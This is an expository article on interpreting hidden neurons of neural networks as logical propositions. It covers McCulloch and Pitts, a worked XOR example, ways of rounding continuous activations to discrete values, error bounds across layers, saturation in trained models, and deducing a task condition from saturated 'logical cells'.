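# Reading hidden neurons as logical propositions: thresholds, quantised activations and what an observer learns

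## What it means to read a neuron as a proposition

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers by passing them through layers of simple units called neurons. The input layer holds the data, such as the squares of a chess board. The output layer holds the answer, and any layers in between are hidden layers. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network gives good answers on a large set of examples. The result is a long list of numbers, and no one can tell from reading it why the network gave a particular answer.

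One way to interpret a hidden neuron is to treat it as a statement about the input that is true when the neuron is on and false when it is off. The network's answer may then follow from these statements as a conclusion follows from premises. A logical reading is a rule that assigns statements to neuron values in this way, and an outside observer is the person or program that applies the rule using recorded activations and weights.

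### Neurons and activation functions

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs x1, …, xn by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function f:

z = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn + b

a = f(z)

The number a is the neuron's activation. Whether it looks anything like a truth value depends mostly on f.

| Activation function | Formula | Possible values |
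|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 if z ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 |
| tanh | (e^z − e^−z) / (e^z + e^−z) | between −1 and +1 |
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 and above |
| Clipped ReLU | min(1, max(0, z)) | 0 to 1 |

A step neuron with bias −θ switches on exactly when its weighted sum reaches the threshold θ. The tanh curve has no such jump, but it flattens quickly, reaching 0.995 at z = 3. An activation this close to an end of its range is saturated. Belfiore, Bennequin and Giraud (2021), in *Logical Information Cells I*, make the curve steeper by using tanh(az), where a is a positive constant. At z = 0.5 the activation is 0.46 if a is 1, and 0.9999 if a is 10. ReLU saturates only at the bottom, so it has a clear "off" but no largest value that could stand for "fully on". Observers therefore often count any activation above zero as on. Clipped ReLU caps the activation, and the cap can stand for "fully on".

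### Propositions and what follows from them

A proposition is a statement that is true or false of a given input. For a logical reading, we can identify it with the set of inputs for which it is true, so "White is in check" becomes the set of all boards on which White is in check. Belfiore and colleagues do this. Allen (2021) does too, in *Neural Networks and Denotation*, borrowing the idea from the study of meaning in programming languages.

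Connectives build larger propositions from smaller ones. "A and B" is true when both parts are true, "A or B" when at least one is, and "not A" when A is false. In terms of sets, "and" gives the overlap of two sets, "or" gives their union, and "not" gives everything outside a set. "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false.

A truth assignment makes each basic proposition true or false, and the connectives then determine whether each compound proposition is true. Premises entail a conclusion if every truth assignment that makes all the premises true also makes the conclusion true. For example, "A or B" and "not A" together entail "B". If propositions are represented as sets, the premises entail the conclusion when the intersection of their sets lies inside the conclusion's set.

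Neurons that take only the values 0 and 1 are simple to link to logic. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) pairs each neuron with one basic proposition, which is true when the neuron is at 1 and false when it is at 0. If a network has neurons for A and B, the state (0, 1) makes A false and B true. The state doesn't determine the truth of a third proposition C, so in the paper it represents every truth assignment in which A is false and B is true, whether C is true or false.

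### McCulloch and Pitts

Reading a neuron as a proposition goes back to the first mathematical model of neurons as logical elements, which the psychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). They were writing about brains, but Olshausen and Hillar, in *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI*, trace both digital computers and neural networks to their paper. The paper describes a neuron's response as equivalent to "a proposition which proposed its adequate stimulus". In other words, a neuron's firing amounts to the statement that it has just received the kind of input that makes it fire.

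They wrote Nᵢ(t) for "neuron i fires at time t". A neuron that fires whenever either of two others has just fired obeys

N₃(t) if and only if N₁(t − 1) or N₂(t − 1),

and replacing "or" by "and", or by "and not", gives two more building blocks. In their diagrams a neuron needs two excitatory pulses to fire. If each of two input neurons has two connections to it, either one can set it off, which makes an OR. With one connection each, both must fire, which makes an AND. McCulloch and Pitts proved that formulas of this kind describe every network without loops, and that for every such formula there is a network that behaves as the formula requires. There is one restriction: the formula must come out false when all its parts are false, because their neurons never fire without input. A plain "not A" is therefore out of reach, though "B and not A" is fine. The bias of a modern neuron removes the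 restriction.

Firing matches logic exactly only under the model's assumptions. Firing is all-or-none, so a neuron has two states, as a proposition has two truth values. A fixed number of excited connections makes a neuron fire, regardless of earlier activity, so the same inputs always yield the same truth value. The only delay that matters is at the connections between neurons, so time can advance in equal steps. Two further assumptions are that a single inhibitory pulse blocks firing completely and that the network's structure never changes.

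Piccinini (2004) examines these assumptions one by one. He calls the fixed threshold a radical simplification, because a real neuron cannot fire just after a pulse and its excitability then fluctuates. He considers the assumption about delay crucial. McCulloch and Pitts's colleagues in Chicago described nervous activity with differential equations for the frequency of impulses. By dividing time into steps, McCulloch and Pitts could write each pattern of firing as a logical function of the previous pattern. They knew the last two assumptions were false of brains, but showed that a network that violates them has a counterpart that obeys them and gives the same results, perhaps with a delay. In the case of learning, they wrote that neither of them took the formal equivalence to be "a factual explanation".

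Piccinini also separates two ideas that the 1943 paper conflates. The first is that a proposition can represent a neuron's pulse, as a label in the theorist's notation. The second is that the pulse itself has propositional content, meaning that it is about something. McCulloch wanted to claim both, and inferred that neural events are mental from their logical form. Piccinini expects most readers to find that inference fallacious. A logical reading of an artificial network needs only the first idea.

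### A complete example: XOR

Exclusive or (XOR) is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. No single step neuron can compute it, but a network with a hidden layer can. A single neuron would need a threshold θ above 0 to stay off for the input (0, 0). Each weight would have to be at least θ so that either input alone could switch the neuron on. The two weights would then sum to at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the neuron would also fire for (1, 1), where it should be off. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) explain the difficulty in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* by noting that the input patterns that overlap least have to produce the same output.

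Take two hidden step neurons and one output neuron:

- h1 = 1 if x1 + x2 ≥ 1, otherwise 0
- h2 = 1 if x1 + x2 ≥ 2, otherwise 0
- output = 1 if h1 − h2 ≥ 1, otherwise 0

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 (OR) | h2 (AND) | h1 − h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

h1 = 1 means "at least one input is 1", and h2 = 1 means "both inputs are 1". On the second and third rows, the hidden layer therefore gives two premises: at least one input is 1, and not both are. The first is true of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the second of (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both are true only of (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are the only inputs with output 1. An observer who sees only h1 and h2 can therefore deduce the output, but can't tell which input is 1 when only one of them is. The state h1 = 0, h2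 = 1 never occurs, because "both" entails "at least one".

### When the activation is 0.37

A designer built this network by hand. Training usually uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Rumelhart and colleagues point out that this doesn't work with step neurons, because the slope of the step is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite. Trained networks therefore mostly use functions with a usable slope, so their neurons can output intermediate values such as 0.37.

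Suppose we replace the steps in the XOR network with clipped ReLU, so that h1 = clip(x1 + x2), h2 = clip(x1 + x2 − 1) and the output is clip(h1 − h2), where clip sets numbers below 0 to 0 and numbers above 1 to 1. On the four clean inputs, every neuron keeps the same value as before. If noise changes the input (1, 0) to (1, 0.37), then h1 is 1, h2 is 0.37 and the output is 0.63, which rounds to 1.

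When h2 has an activation of 0.37, whether an observer reads "both inputs are 1" as true depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the observer reads it as false and deduces the output 1, which agrees with the network. With a cut-off of 0.3, and the same weights and input, the observer reads it as true and deduces 0, which is wrong. The output neuron itself receives 0.37, not the rounded value. An observer who wants a logical reading has to either choose a way of rounding or keep the number and treat it as a degree of truth, and McCulloch and Pitts did not need to do either.

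### Tracking, sufficiency and use

"This neuron means that both inputs are 1" can express three different claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The tracking claim is that a neuron's value varies with the truth of a proposition. This holds without exception in the XOR network, but only statistically in trained networks, where a high score can mislead. Allen trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons to choose which piece to move on a chess board. He then trained "observer models" to detect other facts about the board from the network's activations alone. Two single neurons each let a simple observer judge whether White was ahead in material with an F1 score of 0.86, and Allen concluded that each of them denotes material advantage. F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases found).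 But White was ahead on 76% of the boards, so an observer that ignores the network and always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 1, which also gives an F1 of about 0.86. The neurons may track material advantage, but this score does not show it. More complex observers, given all the activations, reached 81% accuracy on new boards, which is better evidence that the network carries some of the information, though not that a single neuron does.

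Tracking can also be too easy to establish. Every neuron tracks the proposition "this input switches the neuron on". Allen could list the boards that activated each neuron without being able to name what they had in common. The median neuron was on for about 72% of all boards. A tracking claim becomes informative when the observer can state the proposition without mentioning the neuron, because the observer can then check for it. Allen's example is a model that screens loan applications with race and gender removed from the data. If an observer can still recover either from the activations, the model may be discriminating by proxy.

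The sufficiency claim is that the propositions read from a layer are enough to deduce the output. This can fail even when a neuron tracks its proposition perfectly. One network in Rumelhart and colleagues computes XOR with a single hidden neuron, an AND, and also connects the inputs directly to the output. The hidden neuron is on exactly when both inputs are 1. When it is off, the input may be (0, 0) or (0, 1), which have different answers. The direct connections carry the missing information, so an observer of the hidden layer does not see it.

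Belfiore and colleagues focused on sufficiency. They treat the propositions read from one layer as axioms and ask whether these are enough to decide the network's final question. In one of their tasks, a network has to tell whether the eye, the hand or both made a pointing movement. If one neuron's value excludes the eye alone and another's excludes the hand alone, "both" follows. They report that with two hidden layers, single neurons generally could not settle the question, but groups of neurons could. They concede that the result depends partly on which propositions the experimenters chose to look for. When the propositions are sufficient, an observer gains an argument for each answer, with steps that someone else can check.

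The use claim is that the network's computation depends on the states that carry the propositions. Neither a perfect record of activations nor a valid deduction establishes this. For example, the XOR network could have a third hidden neuron, h3, that copies h2 but connects to the output with weight 0. It would track "both inputs are 1" as well as h2 does, and an observer could deduce every answer from h1 and h3, yet the network would give the same answers without h3. An intervention, which sets an activation by hand, shows the difference. For the input (1, 1), forcing h2 from 1 to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, while forcing h3 to 0 leaves the output at 0. An observer who hopes to correct a network by editing its states, or to predict the effect of such an edit, needs the use claim to be true.

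Interventions can test a whole reading as well as a single neuron. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested small networks trained on XOR. They changed a variable in a candidate logical algorithm, made the matching change to the network's activations, and compared the two outputs. This is a much harder test than tracking, but it did not single out one reading. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, both algorithms they tried passed perfectly.

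## Turning continuous activations into discrete values

An observer can round the activations of an existing network, or change the network so that its neurons produce discrete or nearly discrete values. Rounding lets the observer study the original network, but it can discard detail that later layers need. Changing the network leaves less detail to lose, but what the observer learns from the changed network may not hold for the original.

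### Cutting at a fixed point

The simplest method compares every activation with the same number. For tanh the obvious cut is 0, the middle of the range, and for clipped ReLU it is 0.5. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) writes the second rule as

r(a) = 1 if a ≥ 0.5, and 0 if a < 0.5,

and applies it to scores for how strongly a concept is present in an input. For neurons it usually marks only a top fraction of activations as on, such as the highest 5%.

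A fixed cut ignores how a neuron's activations are spread out. *BWTA* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In one set of activations, about 57% rounded to zero when zero was an available value. When only −1 and +1 were available, each of these tiny values had to become one or the other, so −0.01 and +0.01 ended up as far apart as −1 and +1. *BWTA* therefore keeps zero as a third value. Belfiore and colleagues also use three values, with cuts at −1/3 and +1/3.

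An observer can also fit the cut to each neuron. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, try one cut t after another and keep the one with the highest purity for a class of inputs:

purity(t) = share of the class with activation ≥ t + share of all other inputs with activation < t

If 90% of the class reaches the cut and 80% of the other inputs stay below it, the purity is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. A perfect cut scores 2, and a neuron unrelated to the class scores about 1. Geng and colleagues call neurons cut this way "soft switches" because they sometimes come on for the wrong class. The search picks the cut that best separates the class from other inputs, so an observer should measure purity again on inputs not used in the search. Purity also doesn't measure whether later layers respond to the same cut.

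### Clustering the recorded activations

In the 1990s, Rudy Setiono and Huan Liu let the recorded activations determine both the values and their number. Setiono and Liu, in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, reported that rules extracted from networks preserve the networks' high predictive accuracy. Lu, Setiono and Liu, in *NeuroRule* (1995, posted online in 2017), set out the clustering procedure for tanh neurons:

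1. Choose a tolerance between 0 and 1, and let the neuron's activation on the first training example start a cluster.
2. Go through the other examples in turn. If an activation lies within the tolerance of the nearest cluster, add it to that cluster. Otherwise, start a new one.
3. Give each cluster the average of its members as its value.
4. Substitute these values for the activations, run the network and check its accuracy. If accuracy has fallen too far, reduce the tolerance and start again.

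A network was trained on 1,000 artificial records of people, each assigned to group A or B by a formula based on age and salary. Pruning left 17 of the 386 connections and three hidden neurons. A tolerance of 0.6 reduced the first neuron's continuous activations to the values −1, 0 and 1, the second's to 0 and 1, and the third's to −1, 0.24 and 1. The network kept its accuracy with these discrete values.

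The value 0.24 looks like something an observer could round away, but the network's outputs rule this out. These are six of the eighteen combinations:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output for group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A value of 0.24 in neuron 3 leads to the same answer as −1 when neuron 1 is at −1, but to the same answer as +1 when neuron 1 is at 0. Merging 0.24 with either neighbouring value would change one of these answers, so no two-way cut on neuron 3 can reproduce the table.

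The accuracy check in step 4 is an intervention, since the network runs on the rounded values. If accuracy holds, the discarded detail probably matters little to the network's answers, at least on the training examples. But individual answers can change while accuracy stays the same, because new errors and new successes can cancel out. Fidelity, the share of inputs on which two systems give the same answer, is a stricter test. The clusters can also depend on the order of the examples.

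Clustering finds the discrete values a neuron takes but doesn't identify which inputs produce each value. When a neuron has too many inputs to describe this directly, Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, trains and prunes a new, smaller network with one output for each discrete value.

### Training with steps and a surrogate gradient

A step function has no usable slope, so a surrogate gradient uses one function to compute the output and another to compute the slope. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is 0.3. The step function gives an output of exactly 1. To update the weights, the training program uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve (the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z)) at 0.3, which is about 0.24. This slope is wrong for the step, but it usually changes the weights in a useful direction. This method is called the straight-through estimator.

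Contreras, Marini and colleagues (2022), in *A DEXiRE for Extracting Propositional Rules from Neural Networks via Binarization*, apply the idea to an already trained network. They copy it, replace the hidden layers with layers that output −1 or +1, keep the weights, and train the copy further. On three two-class problems, the extracted rules gave the same answer as the original network for 90% of breast tumours, 95% of banknotes and 90% of diabetes patients. These figures combine the effects of rounding, further training and rule extraction, so they don't show how much each contributed to the disagreements.

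### Making the activation function steeper

A steeper curve pushes activations towards the ends while keeping a slope everywhere. To find where tanh reaches 0.95, solve tanh(x) = 0.95:

x = ½ ln((1 + 0.95)/(1 − 0.95)) = ½ ln 39 ≈ 1.83

For tanh(4x), 4x must equal 1.83, so x ≈ 0.46. The range of weighted sums that leaves the neuron unsaturated shrinks from between −1.83 and 1.83 to between −0.46 and 0.46.

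Multiplying the weighted sum by 4 has the same effect as multiplying the neuron's weights and bias by 4. Training can therefore undo the steepening by shrinking the weights, or produce it without the factor of 4 by enlarging them.

Steep activation functions make training harder. At a weighted sum of 1, the slope of tanh(x) is 0.42, while that of tanh(4x) is only 0.005, so gradient descent barely changes the weights. *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) describes this problem for sigmoid neurons that need to stay near 1. One remedy is to start with a gentle curve and steepen it during training. *Cross-Layer Error Compensation and Finite-Sample Feature-Statistics Matching for Extreme Low-Bit Quantization* (2026) applies this to weight quantisation. It represents each weight as a scale times tanh(βz), raises β from 1 to 16, and uses the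 exact sign of z when computing outputs in the last fifth of training.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, applied gradual steepening to activations. They had trained small transformers on Python code with most weights set to zero, and isolated the few neurons and channels needed for each of 20 simple tasks. At each of these neurons and channels, they inserted a function that initially left the activation unchanged and ended as a step between two levels. They tried initial thresholds a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from the smallest to the largest activation, and set the two levels to the average activation on each side of the threshold.

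### When the next neuron's sign survives rounding

Suppose each activation hᵢ lies within e of its rounded value rᵢ. The next neuron's weighted sum is s = Σwᵢhᵢ + b with the actual activations and s′ = Σwᵢrᵢ + b with the rounded ones. The bias cancels when we subtract:

|s − s′| = |Σwᵢ(hᵢ − rᵢ)| ≤ e Σ|wᵢ|

So if |s′| is greater than e Σ|wᵢ|, then s and s′ have the same sign, and a neuron with its cut at zero gets the same reading from both.

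If a neuron has weights 2, −1.5 and 1, and rounding changes each activation by at most e = 0.05, the weighted sum changes by at most 4.5 × 0.05 = 0.225. With a bias of 0 and activations rounded to −1 or +1, the eight possible sums are ±0.5, ±1.5, ±2.5 and ±4.5. All are further than 0.225 from zero, so rounding never changes the sign. With a bias of 0.4, the state (1, 1, −1) gives a rounded sum of −0.1, which is close enough to zero that rounding can change the sign. If the actual activations are 0.999, 0.95 and −0.95, the actual sum is 0.023, so the neuron is on although the observer deduces that it is off.

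The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it allows for the worst case, in which every error pushes the sum the same way. *NeuroRule* shows how cautious it can be, since the network there kept its accuracy with a tolerance of 0.6. The gap between the worst case and the typical error grows with the width of the layer. For 1,000 weights of size 0.1 and e = 0.05, the errors could move the sum by at most 5. If they were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they would typically move it by no more than about 0.16.

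### How errors build up over layers

If the next neuron feeds a further layer, its activation must be close to its rounded value as well as have the correct sign. For example, a network might have activation function tanh(4z) and three neurons in each layer, whose rounded values are always −1, −1 and +1. Neuron 1 is fully saturated. Neuron 3's weights from the previous layer are 2, −1.5 and 1, and neuron 2's are the same with opposite signs. In the first layer, neurons 2 and 3 differ from their rounded values by 0.05.

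| Layer | Actual activations | Sum sent to neuron 3 in the next layer | Same sum from rounded values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, −0.95, 0.95 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1, −0.905, 0.905 | 0.263 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1, −0.782, 0.782 | −0.044 | 0.5 |

The signs in the first three layers are all correct, but an observer who deduces the fourth layer from the rounded third layer gets +1 for neuron 3, whose actual activation is about −0.17.

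A stricter condition prevents this. For tanh(4z) to come within 0.05 of an end, the actual sum must be at least 0.458 from zero. Rounding can change the sum by up to 0.225, so the rounded sum must be at least 0.683 from zero. If every neuron meets this condition, each layer returns the activations to within 0.05 of an end, and the error never grows. Doubling the weights would be enough here, because the rounded sum becomes 1 and the required distance rises only to 0.908.

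ReLU has no upper limit at which activations saturate. With weights like these, the largest possible error is multiplied by 4.5 at each layer, so an error of 0.05 can grow to 0.225 after one layer and 1.01 after two.

### How far trained networks saturate

Some of the clearest measurements come from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward. One type, the LSTM, has neurons called gates, whose activations between 0 and 1 control whether a memory cell keeps, changes or passes on its contents. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code, and counted how often each gate was below 0.1 or above 0.9. In the second and third layers, many gates were near 0 or 1 most of the time, but first-layer gates mostly had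 intermediate values. The first-layer pattern appeared in all their models, and they could not explain it. In the GRU, a simpler network similar to the LSTM, some first-layer gates almost never reached one of the two extremes.

Several of the gates that control forgetting were saturated, with values almost always above 0.9. They are easy to round, but an observer learns little about any particular input from a proposition that is true of nearly every input.

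Networks can be trained to saturate more. Li, He and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training*, pushed gates towards 0 or 1 and found no loss of performance. The gates also became less sensitive to small changes in their inputs, as expected on the flat part of the activation curve.

Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) found in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* that transformer weights tend to grow during training. They defined the saturated version of a network f with weights θ as the limit of f(x; cθ) as c goes to infinity, and proved that a network approaches this version if all its weights grow without limit at the same rate. They also multiplied the weights of trained language models by 1,000 and compared the internal activations before and after using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same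 direction.

| Model | Similarity to the saturated version |
|---|---|
| T5 and XLNet, final layer | at least 0.9 |
| RoBERTa, second-to-last layer | 0.94 |
| RoBERTa, final layer | 0.65 |
| Small transformers | 1.00 |

BERT scored lower than the other pretrained models. In T5 and XLNet the similarity was higher in later layers, although one might expect errors to accumulate. These results are limited evidence for a logical reading because cosine similarity ignores the size of the activations, so a ReLU neuron can score well while its output grows a thousandfold. The score also does not measure how many individual neurons are close to a fixed value.

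ReLU saturates only at the bottom, so rounding "off" to 0 causes no error, but no single "on" value is close to every positive activation. GELU and SiLU, smoother variants that many transformers use, behave similarly, except that they dip slightly below zero before flattening out.

Asghari, Ram and Sinha (2026), in *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations*, found that the ReLU neurons of a small transformer were on 13% of the time when the hidden layer was 4 times as wide as its input, 9% at 8 times and 6% at 16 times. Most of these neurons therefore output exactly zero at any moment, and only the few that are on are hard to turn into discrete values. In Allen's chess network, by contrast, the typical neuron was on for most boards.

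A one-sided neuron can still be read as a proposition if all activations above some threshold have the same effect. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) examines a transformer trained to decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of truth values makes it true. Each relevant neuron has a weight above 2.9 on the answer "satisfiable", so an activation above 2 adds more than 5.8 to that answer's score. This is enough to decide the answer if we ignore the other neurons. The threshold of 2 is therefore based on the neuron's effect on the output, which is a better reason for choosing it than its position in the range of activations.

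### What rounding costs in accuracy

How much accuracy a network loses with discrete activations depends heavily on whether it was trained with them. Asghari and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 121 tasks with tabular data, once with ordinary activations and once with binary ones. On the classification tasks, binary ReLU networks lost a median of 0.43 percentage points of accuracy when the hidden layer was 128 times as wide as the input, and 0.39 points at 256 times. When they tested layers in which only the most active neurons, at most 10%, stay on, the median loss was close to zero, and the data ruled out a median loss above 0.4 points at any width.

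On every task where the network had to predict a number, binary activations lowered the share of variance explained, by 0.010 to 0.038 in the layers with few active neurons and by 0.015 to 0.068 in the ReLU layers. This makes sense, since a classifier's output only has to fall on the right side of a boundary, while a predicted number has to be close to the true value. The study shows that a binary network can often do a task about as well as a continuous one, but not that an observer can safely round a continuous network's activations after training. Because the networks had a single hidden layer, the study also doesn't test how errors build up across layers.

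Results for language models are harder to interpret because researchers usually quantise the weights too. Ding and colleagues combined two-valued weights with three-valued activations in BERT. They reduced the number of activation levels in small steps and gave the final, three-valued stage half the training time. The average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, fell by 3.5%.

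Rounding after training can be much more damaging. *BWLA* (2026) tests instruction-tuned language models with one-bit weights. When activations were also rounded to 6 bits, which allows 64 values, models quantised with earlier methods fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing on the multiple-choice test MMLU, and to zero on a programming test and a mathematics test. *BWLA*'s own method held up much better, so these losses were not inevitable. Because the one-bit weights had already degraded the models, the results don't show how 6-bit activations would affect an intact one.

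Gao and colleagues' experiment is closer to what an observer wants, because it rounds activations only in the parts of a network that perform a known task. The network could often still perform the task after rounding, though the results were very noisy. Larger models were generally easier to round. Models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits, which made their connections easier to trace, but their activations were generally harder to round to values that could be read as true or false.

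### What a cut discards

A single threshold at 0.5 treats 0.51 and 0.99 as the same value, even when the difference matters. Some channels in Gao and colleagues' models take three meaningful values, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Others grow steadily through the text and direct the model's attention towards recent words. In the circuit that closes brackets, one channel carries the average of an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later component applies a threshold to it. Because it is an average, the same nesting depth gives a smaller activation in a longer text, which causes the model to make mistakes on long lists.

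Forcing activations to be binary during training does not necessarily remove this information. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express part of a language model's computation through many features, few of them active at once. Many such features are easy to interpret only when they are strongly active. Restricting the features to 0 or 1 made the average feature easier to interpret, but the language model's predictions became worse when it ran on the reconstruction. Some binary features were also on for more than half of all tokens (words or pieces of words) and had no clear meaning, whereas no continuous feature was on for more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information once carried by weak activations had moved into these binary features. When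 they weighted each feature by how often it was on, the binary features were no easier to interpret than the continuous ones. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses binary features, which have no strength, so it has to estimate one separately for an analysis that needs it.

A cut also separates inputs that the network treats almost alike. With a cut at 0.5, activations of 0.49 and 0.51 give opposite propositions, although the next layer receives nearly the same number. An observer can choose a tolerance e and count the inputs for which every activation is within e of its rounded value. The rounding condition then applies to those inputs, and the observer can mark the rest as undecided. This makes the reading more reliable but less complete, and the undecided inputs may well include the borderline cases that people most want explained.

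## Assigning propositions to saturated neurons and deducing the answer

Rounding reduces a neuron's activations to a few values but does not determine what those values mean. Belfiore and colleagues work out the meaning of a value from the inputs it rules out. If a neuron always outputs −1 when the hand moves alone, an output of +1 shows that the hand did not move alone.

### From recorded activations to excluded conditions

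In their pointing task, each input represents a movement in some direction by the eye alone (E), the hand alone (H) or both together (EH). These three alternatives are the conditions. A neuron's activation can depend on the condition, the direction or both. The method looks for logical cells, which are neurons that stay near one end of their range under at least one condition, whatever the direction. Belfiore and colleagues first found them by looking at plots and later automated the search:

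1. Run the trained network on many inputs whose condition is known, and record every neuron's activation.
2. Count activations below −1/3 as −1, those above +1/3 as +1, and the rest as 0.
3. Call a neuron logical for a condition if more than 80% of its activations under that condition fall in the same interval.
4. If that interval is −1, treat the value +1 as excluding the condition. If it is +1, treat −1 as excluding it.
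5. Make a table with a row for each value of each neuron and a column for each condition. Enter 0 where the value excludes the condition and 1 everywhere else.

Step 4 uses contraposition, the rule that "if P then Q" is equivalent to "if not Q then not P". "If H, then −1" implies that any other value means "not H". It doesn't imply that −1 means H, because other conditions may also produce −1. Strictly, an activation in the middle interval would also exclude H, but the method draws no conclusion from it.

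How much a neuron can exclude depends on how many conditions hold it at an end, and at which end:

| Conditions that fix the neuron | What +1 leaves possible | What −1 leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| H at −1 | E or EH | anything |
| E and EH at +1 | anything | H |
| E at +1, H at −1 | E or EH | H or EH |
| H at +1, E and EH at −1 | H | E or EH |
| E, H and EH at +1 | anything | does not occur |

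All three conditions fix the neurons in the last two rows. An observer can use the first neuron to distinguish H from the other two conditions, but learns nothing from the second, because every condition fixes it at the same end of its range.

### Deducing the condition from three neurons

Suppose a layer has three neurons. Each is fixed at one extreme under one condition and at the opposite extreme under another, and can vary with direction under the third.

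| Neuron | Fixed at +1 by | Fixed at −1 by | +1 means | −1 means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | H | EH | E or H | E or EH |
| II | E | H | E or EH | H or EH |
| III | E | EH | E or H | H or EH |

No single neuron identifies the condition, since each value leaves two possibilities. Together the three neurons have eight possible states, and the observer keeps only the conditions that all three values allow:

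| I | II | III | I allows | II allows | III allows | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | E, H | E, EH | E, H | E |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | E, H | E, EH | H, EH | contradiction |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | E, H | H, EH | E, H | H |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | E, H | H, EH | H, EH | H |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | E, EH | E, EH | E, H | E |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | E, EH | E, EH | H, EH | EH |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | E, EH | H, EH | E, H | contradiction |
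| −1 | −1 | −1 | E, EH | H, EH | H, EH | EH |

In the second row, neurons I and II rule out everything except E, and neuron III rules out E. In the seventh, I and II rule out everything except EH, which III also rules out. Neither state can therefore occur if saturation is perfect. An E input fixes II and III at +1, an H input fixes I at +1 and II at −1, and an EH input fixes I and III at −1. Each condition therefore has two possible states, and the direction of the movement determines which one occurs.

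All three neurons are necessary. Without III, the state I = −1, II = +1 could come from either E or EH. Trained networks with two hidden layers contained neurons of all three types.

Belfiore and colleagues apply two tests to a set of neurons. The set is "complete" if every state without a contradiction leaves exactly one condition. It is "good enough" if, for each condition, the neurons which that condition fixes are sufficient to identify it. They state that a set can pass one test and fail the other. Their example combines neuron I with two others:

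- neuron IV, where +1 means E and −1 means H or EH
- neuron V, where +1 means EH and −1 means E or H

They argue that this set is complete but not good enough, because an H input leaves the values of IV and V unknown. This appears to be a mistake. If +1 in neuron IV means E, then by contraposition an H input must give −1, and the same reasoning gives −1 in neuron V. These two values leave only H, so neurons IV and V can identify all three conditions without neuron I.

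The two tests always agree when every exclusion comes from a saturation. Suppose the neurons fixed by condition A don't exclude condition B. Setting the remaining neurons to values that B allows then gives a state that leaves both open, so the set isn't complete. Conversely, if a state leaves both A and B open, it contains all the values fixed by A. Those values don't exclude B, so the set isn't good enough.

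### What the 80% rule does to the deduction

Contraposition is valid for a rule without exceptions, but the method accepts a neuron that breaks the rule on almost 20% of inputs. Suppose a neuron is at −1 for 80% of H inputs and at +1 for the other 20%, while E and EH inputs each produce +1 half the time. If the three conditions are equally common, one in six of the inputs that produce +1 is an H input, although +1 supposedly excludes H. If 80% of all inputs are H and the other two conditions make up 10% each, H accounts for 62% of the inputs that produce +1:

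0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.16 / 0.26 ≈ 0.62

The observer would then be wrong more often than right. Most logical cells in the deeper networks did better than the rule requires, with around 95% of activations in one interval. At 95%, the share of H inputs among those that produce +1 falls from 62% to 29%. An observer should therefore measure this share directly, as well as how often H produces −1.

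Errors also combine when a deduction uses several neurons. In the three-neuron example, each condition fixes two of the neurons. Suppose each of these two independently goes to the wrong end with probability f, and the third is equally likely to be at either end. The observer then reaches the right conclusion with probability (1 − f)², a contradiction with probability f(1 − f), and a wrong conclusion with probability f.

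| Error rate of each fixed neuron | Right conclusion | Contradiction | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.25% | 4.75% | 5% |
| 20% | 64% | 16% | 20% |

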